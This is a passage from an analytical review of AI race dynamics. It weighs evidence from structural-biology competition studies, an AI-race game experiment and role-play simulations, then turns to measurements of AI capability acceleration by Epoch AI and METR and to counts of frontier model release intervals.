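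The centres spent more time on important proteins, while the other laboratories spent less. By this estimate, competition shortened high-potential projects by about 20%. Quality fell somewhat even at the centres, either because they cared a little about being first or because important proteins are harder. Hill and Stein therefore consider 0.39 a cautious estimate of the harm to quality.

The centres also submitted their structures sooner, after an average of 0.6 years compared with 1.7 years elsewhere, largely because they usually didn't write a paper. Since their scientists had the least reason to race, a simple comparison of average speeds would have suggested that competition slows research down.

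Another test compared human proteins, which attract more competition because they may have medical uses, with similar proteins from other species. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and Hill and Stein estimate that this extra competition cut about two months from a project and lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. The test assumes that human proteins differ in quality only because of competition. That is hard to prove, though human proteins were slightly simpler than the others, which should have raised their quality.

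In an experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine having preliminary results for a project. They told some that there was less than a 10% chance that anyone else was working on something very similar, and others that the chance was greater than 90%. They assigned the two versions at random, so the importance of the project could not explain any difference between the groups. Those told a rival was unlikely said they would take 17 months to finish, and those told one was likely said 11.

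Rivalry accounts for about a third of the speed of the scientists who expected a rival. The scientists only said what they would do, though, and people may misjudge that. They also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, with a drop of 3.4%. Hill and Stein put the same questions to scientists in other fields, from ecology to optics, and got 8,237 complete answers from nearly 100,000 people contacted. In every field, those who expected a rival planned to finish sooner.

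### When a faster start delays a good result

Rushing can delay the result that people need. Hill and Stein give the example of a biologist who could produce a structure with a resolution of 2.5 ångströms in a year, or one of 3.0 ångströms in six months. Designing drugs usually requires a resolution of about 2.5 ångströms or better. If she rushes, somebody who wants the better structure has to grow a new crystal and start almost from scratch, which takes another year. The structure needed for drug design then arrives after 18 months instead of 12.

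Later teams seem to repair most of the damage. Hill and Stein found that the best structure eventually submitted for each protein recovered about three quarters of the lost quality. But redoing a typical structure costs about $120,000, and they estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 improving rushed work.

Whether something similar happens in AI depends on how easily developers can build on a hurried model. Bird surveys are easy to extend. If an ornithologist publishes a survey of 350 species to beat a rival, someone else can add another 350 without repeating the first survey. A software fault in an AI product may also be easy to correct after release, but a mistake early in a long training run may be harder to correct, as with a poor crystal.

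Nobody has comparable data on AI developers. Hill and Stein could compare thousands of similar projects, measure the quality of each on a common scale and find scientists who did the same work with less reason to race. There are only a few frontier developers, they keep most projects' starting dates secret, and there is no publicly funded laboratory that trains models of the same size and doesn't care who finishes first. A survey experiment would be easier to repeat with AI developers. Researchers could ask engineers at AI companies how long they would spend on a model if they knew that no competitor was within a year of them.

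### An AI race with paid volunteers

Researchers can also build an artificial race and watch people take part in it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited volunteers online and paired them. Each player played a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people, who made 2,888 decisions after their first round.

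In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. Each round, Unsafe also earned a player 2.4 points if the rival chose Safe and 2 if the rival chose Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all the points from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% group, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of a setback.

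Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting any data, so they could not choose them to fit the results. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time in the 90% group and 55.8% in the 60% group. Their choice of gamble didn't predict their moves.

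The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people in the other groups had played. Its players chose Unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time, which suggests that people did respond to risk when it was very low. But about 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

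### What players did when a rival took risks

The paper's title comes from exploratory results. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their predictions had failed, so the results are better treated as ideas to test in the next experiment than as confirmed findings.

The clearest pattern is that players copied each other. In one of the main regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time. The pattern was weaker in a different model, planned in advance to test attitudes to risk, and fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). That model allows each pair to have its own general level of Unsafe play, which removes some of the apparent copying. It may remove too much, because two strangers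 matched at random could have reached a similar level by influencing each other.

The evidence that being ahead or behind affected players' choices is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, a lead was instead estimated to slightly raise the odds of choosing Unsafe again. Players sometimes took fewer risks when they were ahead, but "falling behind drives unsafe development" seems too strong a summary of that pattern.

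The rules may also explain why players who were behind took risks. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was far behind and likely to lose could choose Unsafe with little risk of one. In a real AI race, an accident at a company in third place could still do a great deal of harm to the company and everyone else.

The experiment cannot show how much competition contributed to any of this, because every player had a rival and the same incentive to beat them. Only the maximum risk differed between groups. Measuring the effect of rivalry would have required another group of players who each worked alone towards a fixed target.

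In an experiment reported in 2019, Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex varied competition itself, using a simpler game. Players uncovered evidence piece by piece before guessing the answer to a question, much as scientists decide when they have enough data to publish. Those who competed against another player gathered less evidence and made more mistakes than those who played alone. This supports Hill and Stein's finding about rushed work, although guessing with less evidence is very different from developing an AI model.

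### Role-playing the race

Intelligence Rising is a much richer game, in which teams play governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft or Baidu, trying to develop very powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports observations from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. An independent expert held structured interviews with three of the researchers, who had run the games, about what kept happening.

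The facilitators recall that the companies usually ended up racing. Company teams told governments how much they cared about safety, but often gave it a low priority in private. Players tried to gather as many researchers, chips and data as they could. Teams often reached the most advanced kind of AI at about the same time. Theft of a rival's model or methods was one of the most common events, and it may have helped followers keep up, though the facilitators' account doesn't establish that.

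The games also included events that could not have happened in the two-player experiment. Companies tended to side with their own governments. Teams agreed to slow down, but they found it hard to trust each other and often deceived each other. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed progress without stopping it. When one bloc was about to win, the other sometimes attacked it to prevent it from using its new AI.

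These games are good for finding consequences that nobody had thought of. A player who proposes a treaty faces other players who may see a way around it, which is hard to imagine alone. Planners have long used scenarios for this purpose. The best-known example is the oil company Shell, which used them to cope with the 1973 oil crisis better than most of its competitors. But a scenario only has to be plausible, and the fact that something happens often in a game is not evidence that it is likely in the real world.

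Intelligence Rising is particularly weak evidence that AI developers are in an arms race, because its designers built the game around conditions resembling a race to advanced AI, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The pace of progress is also part of the design, so the game can't show whether competition would make AI develop faster. Players know what the exercise is about, and reckless play doesn't put their jobs or money at risk.

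The report also relies on the memories of people who ran the games. They say that patterns occurred "often" or "generally", so readers can't tell whether companies raced in 25 games or in 40. Over the period, they also became much more worried that a race could lead to war, which might have made the games that ended in conflict easier to remember.

Facilitators could learn more by turning the exercise into an experiment. They could run the same scenario many times, tell the leading company in half the games that its nearest rival is two years behind, and record how much that company spends on safety and how soon it releases its models.

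## Whether AI capabilities are improving at a rising rate

To find out whether AI is advancing at a rising rate, researchers have to measure real models on a scale that still works after several years of progress. A game can't show the real rate because its designers decide how fast the technology advances.

Most of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Their measurements suggest that progress sped up during 2024, at least in mathematics and programming. It is much less clear whether progress has kept speeding up since.

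### Many tests on one scale

A test that challenges today's best models would have been hopeless for those of 2023, and a test that suited the models of 2023 is now too easy. Percentage scores can mislead even while a test is still useful. Suppose a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take a question with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and a series of models whose ability rises by 2 units a year from −4. Their chances of success are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Progress seems to speed up and then slow down, although ability rose at the same rate throughout.

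Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this formula to combine several mathematics tests into one index. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the results at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general capability, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests.

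Each extra point on the ECI multiplies the odds of answering a given question correctly by the same factor, so the index works like a logarithm. Acceleration therefore means that the number of points gained per year is rising.

The scale is arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. All other scores can change when new test results come in. In Epoch AI's data from around the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead.

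### Measuring ability in working time

METR measures AI capability in a more natural unit, the time tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR pays skilled people, mostly software engineers, machine-learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. AI models then try each task six times, and METR finds each model's time horizon by fitting a curve that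 relates its chance of success to task length.

Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, and its time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time, is one hour. The model may need only ten minutes for a task that takes a person an hour, since AI models usually work several times faster than people.

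A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks that are about as long as its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The people METR hires are also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might finish sooner.

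### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether four measures of AI capabilities were accelerating: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and a measure from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves. They differ in what happens to the yearly gain.

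| Curve | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Stays the same |
| Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest | Stays the same within each group |
| Line with at most one bend | Changes once or not at all |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Keeps rising, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | Keeps rising, at a pace that depends on the exponent |
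| Exponential | Keeps rising, eventually by a nearly constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite on a particular date |

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For ECI, it first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and checked it against later models. It then repeated the process, adding one observation at a time, until it reached the end of the data. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit's last observation.

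Frequent releases could make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways and reached the same main conclusions each time. One of these ways replaced individual releases with a daily score that rose smoothly from each record to the next.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The two straight lines gave the best predictions for those three. Reasoning models started higher than other models, and their scores rose two to three times as fast.

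Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the data best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions developers haven't focused on in training. The data also included only about a year from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

### A step up or continuing acceleration?

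When two straight lines describe progress, it accelerates only once. The best models gain more points a year after the change than before it, but the new rate stays constant. A single jump in *k* had the same effect in Richardson's arms-race equations.

In an update that uses data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. This faster rate has stayed nearly constant. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

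Claude Fable 5 still held the record on 1 September, twelve weeks after its release, and by then the record was almost three points below the trend line. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because an earlier record, set by OpenAI's o1, lasted fifteen weeks, and the data end just before the cluster of releases in the first week of September.

Epoch AI's test does not rule out continuing acceleration, however. To check the rankings, the team removed parts of the data and ranked the curves again. Several curves with ever-rising gains also did well on each of the three measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The two lines may also have done well partly because of hindsight, since nobody fitting curves in June 2024 would have known to put models that didn't yet exist into a separate group.

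The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that growth in ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October.

Over a short period, growth with a constant doubling time is hard to distinguish from growth with a shrinking one. If a time horizon of one hour doubles every four months, it reaches 8 hours after a year and 64 hours after two. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches about 10 hours after a year and more than 400 after two. Measurement error could easily hide the difference after one year but not after two. The shrinking doubling times would also add up to only 40 months, at which point the horizon would be infinite, so the pattern would have to end before then.

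### METR's shrinking doubling time

METR's published estimates of the doubling time have fallen since 2025. A doubling time of *d* months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) a year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17-fold |
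| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

In the original data an exponential curve fitted better than a hyperbolic one. By the definition used here, that is fast progress without acceleration.

The second and third rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which revised the measurements using a larger set of tasks. The revision hardly changed the doubling time for the whole period since 2019, which it put at 196 days. The shorter doubling times appear only when the calculation starts later, as one would expect if progress sped up partway through.

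Signs of this appeared before METR changed the tasks. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically, and concluded that progress had become perhaps 50% faster.

The latest figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November. The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is almost five doublings in the 20 months between the two reports, or one every 4.2 months, which is reasonably close to 3.6 months given how rough the comparison is.

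The four estimates are compatible with a single drop in the doubling time to three or four months, so they do not establish steady acceleration. The doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, but METR had estimated a shorter time in January, 2.9 months, for models since 2024. The estimates also cover different periods and use different tasks, so they are not repeated measurements of the same thing.

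### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

Any single time horizon estimate is highly uncertain. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. METR's set of about 230 tasks must cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and METR (2026) noted in March that the choice of tasks alone often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in each direction.

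METR's time horizons can be wrong even if its doubling time is right. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon is also twice as long as estimated. The trend line on a logarithmic chart would then be higher, but its slope, and therefore the doubling time, would be the same.

ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human task times as uncertain. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed them by a factor of 2.3. But their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

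An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious. Suppose the best horizon appears to rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. If METR overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two, the true rise was from 1 hour to 8, and the doubling time was 5.3 months. If unusually capable people did those tasks, and typical experts would have needed twice as long, the true rise was to 32 hours and the doubling time was 3.2 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this second bias without more data from METR. Long tasks are a particular concern because in January METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

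Changing the tasks can also change the measured growth rate. The January revision lowered the original GPT-4's time horizon from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. This alone shortened the doubling time between the two models from 6.2 months to 4.9. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It corrected another mistake in its measurements that March.

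METR needed new tasks because few of the old ones were still hard for models. If a model completes almost every task, METR has to guess where its success rate would drop to 50%. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours. The November report added much longer tasks, which makes recent models easier to measure but comparisons with older models less certain.

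ECI is less prone to saturation because Epoch AI can add new benchmarks and link them to old ones through models tested on both. Its scores are still imprecise near the frontier. The two highest in the September data were 162.5 and 161.7, each with a 90% interval about six points wide.

A more basic objection to ECI and similar indices is that test results may rank models without measuring the gaps between them. If someone stretched the top half of the scale, every model would keep its rank, but a straight trend would bend upwards. The gaps between ECI scores depend on the formula that relates ability to success. The time horizon is less arbitrary because hours are a standard unit, although nobody knows whether going from one hour to two is as big an improvement as going from ten to twenty. The speed-up in 2024 appears on both scales, which makes the evidence for it more convincing.

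### Mathematics, code and other work

The three Epoch AI measures on which progress is accelerating mostly cover mathematics and programming. A computer can check answers in these subjects, so developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. It has also found that AI models do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of using an automatic test.

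The November report included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on tasks that are hard to score. The failures alone don't show that progress in judgment is slow, because a weak ability can still improve quickly.

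*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that AI is less capable in real work than benchmarks suggest, and is improving more slowly. Naam compared estimates of task length based on ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. By his account, the longest tasks that AI reliably completed at OpenAI would take a person about 12 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

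Naam responds to several criticisms, including that some of the tasks at these companies may be impossible. If 15% were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which would make its horizon look very short. Impossible tasks would less easily explain why the horizon grew slowly, unless employees also gave the models harder tasks as the models improved. Four months is also a short period, and Naam compared the internal data with estimates derived from ECI rather than with horizons that METR measured directly. Still, his data are a good reason not to assume that a tenfold yearly increase on METR's tasks means a tenfold increase in useful work.

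The narrowness of the tests matters less for whether AI could speed up its own development, because much of that development is programming, with results that a computer can check. But developers also have to choose what to research next, and it may take months to find out whether a choice was good.

### What could have caused the step

ECI and the time horizon show when models improved, but they don't show what caused the improvement. Even the link to reasoning models is loose. Epoch AI points out that developers made several changes within a few months of one another: they relied more on reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power to answer each question, and trained them to reason in writing.

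Rivalry might have caused any of these changes, but the two straight lines would look the same if it hadn't. OpenAI may have developed o1 early because it feared Google, or reasoning models may have been the natural next idea even for a company with no competitors.

The list of record-holders doesn't show clearly whether close competition drives progress. Among non-reasoning models, OpenAI set four of the ten ECI records, and Anthropic and Google set three each. Among reasoning models, where progress was more than twice as fast, OpenAI set ten of the thirteen. If close competition did drive progress, one might expect the lead to have changed more often in the faster period. But a company can hold the record with a rival close behind. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that scored only 1.2 points apart, about a month's progress at the current rate.

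Researchers need other kinds of data to separate these causes, such as counts of model releases or evidence from inside a company. METR gathered some evidence from inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

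## Whether new models are released at shorter intervals

By every published count, AI companies release models more often than they did in 2023, but each model tends to improve less on the one before. As a result, the overall rate of improvement has stayed almost constant since the first reasoning models appeared.

### The published counts

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei looked at how often five American and four Chinese developers updated their high-performance models. According to 财闻's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026), the average interval since April 2026 was 44 days, a third of the earlier figure, which was therefore about 130 days. But a company that takes seven months between models can't release two between April and September, so the average may leave out the slowest companies unless Nikkei allowed for this.

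The fall from 73 days to 18 comes from an animated chart that spread on X in September, according to 新智元. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, reposted it and predicted a new model every day by early 2027. The chart combines OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases into one series. The 2023 figure of 73 days is exactly a fifth of a year, so it is probably based on five models. A sixth model would have cut it to 61 days.

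新智元 counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI in the 265 days to 22 September 2026. That is one every 19 days for the two companies combined, but one every 33 days for Anthropic and one every 44 days for OpenAI. Epoch AI's dated list of models, extended with the September launches, also includes six from OpenAI, but seven or nine from Anthropic, depending on whether the mid-priced Sonnet models count as flagships.

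Other counts use different rules. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 67 flagship models from seven developers, treating models launched together as one. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) left out minor updates. Keenable's automatically generated report, *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), included almost every public language model from ten developers.

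| Count | What it covers | Earlier interval | Latest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keenable | Ten developers combined, nearly all models | 17 days (2023) | 4 days |
| Segreto | Seven developers combined, flagships | 38 days (2023) | 8 days |
| 新智元 | OpenAI and Anthropic combined, flagships | 73 days (2023) | 18 days |
| Segreto | OpenAI alone | 103 days (2024) | 35 days |
| Segreto | Anthropic alone | 116 days (2024) | 29 days |
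| SwiftAlerts | Anthropic alone, without minor updates | About 180 days | 61 days |
| Nikkei, reported by 财闻 | Nine developers, each on its own | About 130 days | 44 days |

All of these intervals shrank, but the latest ones range from 4 days to 61. Even for Anthropic alone, SwiftAlerts' and Segreto's intervals differ by a factor of two, although SwiftAlerts' figure covers the year to June 2026 and Segreto's starts in January. Broad trackers are also very noisy. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity* lists 13 models for May 2026 and 59 for September, but it is unlikely that AI progress became four times as fast over the summer.

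Release counts also omit some models. Segreto and SwiftAlerts both list no frontier model from Meta after Llama 4 in April 2025. But Epoch AI's list includes Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026, with a higher score than any Chinese model had reached by then.

### Shorter intervals without faster progress

If eight companies each release a model every 56 days, a new one appears every week on average. If the number of companies doubles, that interval halves, even though no company releases models more often. Segreto thinks this explains most of the fall in the interval between releases from 38 days to 8. OpenAI and Anthropic did shorten the intervals between their own releases, but Google's grew in 2026.

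A company can also shorten the average interval between its releases by selling more kinds of model. On 9 July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, which can be counted as one release or three. Anthropic sells several lines at different prices, so its releases can become more frequent even if it updates each line no more often than before.

The release dates of OpenAI's numbered versions show little sign of a recent speed-up. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI released a new numbered version every 56 days on average. The first four intervals averaged 53 days and the last three averaged 61.

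Some releases are minor updates. Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between March and June 2025, and their ECI scores of 144.6, 143.0 and 145.8 differ by well within the margin of error. In autumn 2026 it released the Gemini 4 models Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon within about two months. 钛媒体's *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”* (2026) calls this trend "release inflation" and argues that users notice less and less difference between successive models.

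Segreto argues that part of the recent speed-up came from developers releasing improvements as they went along instead of saving them for one big annual launch. A company can make that change only once, so it would need something else, such as faster training, to halve the interval again.

### How much each release adds

The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen at a nearly constant yearly rate since the first reasoning models came out. Epoch AI's data also show how often models set new records and by how much.

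| Period | Average interval between records | Average gain per record | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 66 days | 2.7 points | 14.8 points |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 44 days | 1.8 points | 14.9 points |

The interval between records and the gain per record both fell by a third, so the rate of progress stayed the same. Someone who looked only at the dates would wrongly conclude that progress had become 50% faster. About 20 models on Epoch AI's list were released between Claude Fable 5 and mid-August, and none set a record.

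The top-ranked model changes more often than it used to. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, more than three times as long as o1, which held the second-longest lead, according to Epoch AI. Since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks (The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*). The new leader often came from the same company as the old one. Of the 12 changes from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, seven were OpenAI beating its own record.

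Single releases are a poor guide to whether one company is speeding up. Anthropic's Opus line shows why.

| Model | Days since previous Opus | ECI gain |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 75 | 1.4 |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 111 | 5.5 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 73 | 5.0 |
| Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 70 | 1.0 |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 42 | 1.8 |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | 57 | 3.9 |

The rate of improvement between models is hard to measure precisely because each score is uncertain by two or three points, which is as large as many of the gains. Opus 4.7 improved on its predecessor at a measured rate of 5 points a year and Opus 5 at a rate of 25, an apparent fivefold acceleration in three months.

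*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) offers a way round this problem. It proposes a warning threshold for when a company's models start improving five times as fast as a baseline rate. The improvement must cover at least three months, so if a company releases models more often than that, the calculation skips some of them:

rate = (*C*ₙ − *C*ₙ₋ₖ) / (*t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋ₖ)

Here *C* is a model's capability, *t* is its release date (or ideally the date training finished), and *k* is how many releases back the comparison goes. For both Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, the nearest model at least three months older is two releases back. The rates are then 15 and 21 points a year, so the acceleration falls from a factor of 5 to a factor of 1.4.

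Ignoring product names is another way to avoid arguments about what counts as a release. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) uses results from 20 benchmarks to measure how long developers take to beat their own best scores. The median was 2.6 months for OpenAI, 2.9 for Anthropic, 3.0 for xAI, 3.6 for Google and 4.8 for Meta. Meta's figure is less reliable because its models appear on only nine of the benchmarks.

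Dave and colleagues calculated average intervals for 2023–2026 because they needed a realistic delay for a simulation of how companies respond to benchmarks. Averages over the whole period can't show whether the intervals are getting shorter. The calculation also counts a tiny gain in score as much as a large one. Repeating it for each year would still be a better test than counting launches, because a company can't beat its old score by renaming a model.

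### Whether clusters of releases show a response

新智元 counted four Chinese companies that released flagship models between 20 and 24 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on the 23rd. Release dates can cluster by chance, so the timing alone doesn't show that the companies were reacting to one another.

新智元 counted 42 flagships in 265 days, 14 of them American and 28 Chinese. If they had arrived at random, an average five-day period would have contained 42 × 5/265 = 0.79 of them. The chance of four or more in a particular five-day period is then

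1 − e^(−0.79) × (1 + 0.79 + 0.79²/2 + 0.79³/6) ≈ 0.9%

The cluster could still be a coincidence, because nobody picked that week in advance and a cluster could have appeared in any of 261 five-day periods. If these periods were independent, the chance of at least one cluster would be about 90%. They overlap, so one cluster usually shows up in several of them, and the true chance is roughly 60–70%.

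The result depends on which releases we include. Among the 28 Chinese models alone, the chance of four releases within five days at some point is about 20–25%. If we count GPT-5.5 too, the chance of five among all 42 models is perhaps 15–20%. None of these figures is low enough to show that the companies were responding to one another.

Companies also have reasons to choose similar dates without reacting to rivals. Only one of the 2026 models in Epoch AI's list came out on a weekend, and having fewer release days makes clusters more likely. Four Chinese companies released flagship models in the week before the Spring Festival, when they all faced the same holiday deadline.

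OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 5 February and again on 22 September. If OpenAI's six release dates and Anthropic's eight had fallen at random on weekdays, the chance of two or more matches would have been about 2%, or about 6% if both companies released models only from Tuesday to Thursday. This is some evidence that at least one of them adjusts its dates to the other's. The evidence would be stronger if somebody had proposed the test before seeing the dates.

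As with GPT-6 Astra, though, only the release date could have been a response to a rival's model. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) said that Google's Gemini 3 "kicked off a flurry" of announcements in late 2025, starting with Claude Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.5 came out only six days after Gemini 3 Pro, too soon for Anthropic to have built it in response. The Chinese developer Z.ai likewise released GLM-5 within a week of Claude Opus 4.6, and Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* says there is no suggestion that GLM-5 borrowed from it.

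An unexpected delay at one company would be a better test, because rivals racing that company might then take more time over their own releases. 钛媒体 reported that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, cancelled the launch because of safety and alignment problems, and released a retrained model as GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Google kept releasing Gemini 4 models during the delay. But one delay of about a month is too little evidence to support a conclusion, and Google may not have known about it.

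### How quickly followers catch up

If followers caught up faster and faster, leaders would have less time to profit from each new model. The best evidence is about open models, which anyone can download and run. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found, using ECI, that the best open models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. The same group had found a lag of three months in October 2025, so the gap may have grown slightly.

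Estimates of this kind of lag are imprecise. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 5 February but lower than GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March. Kimi K3 was therefore between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind, depending on which of the two we compare it with. By the same method, DeepSeek's R1 was between one and four months behind in January 2025. These two estimates are no evidence that followers are catching up faster.

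Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The choice of benchmark also affects the size of the gap. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that models from different years should not be compared on a single set of tests, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. They say that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the same programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow rapidly, and that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. By that standard, open models have made more progress than the ECI lags suggest.

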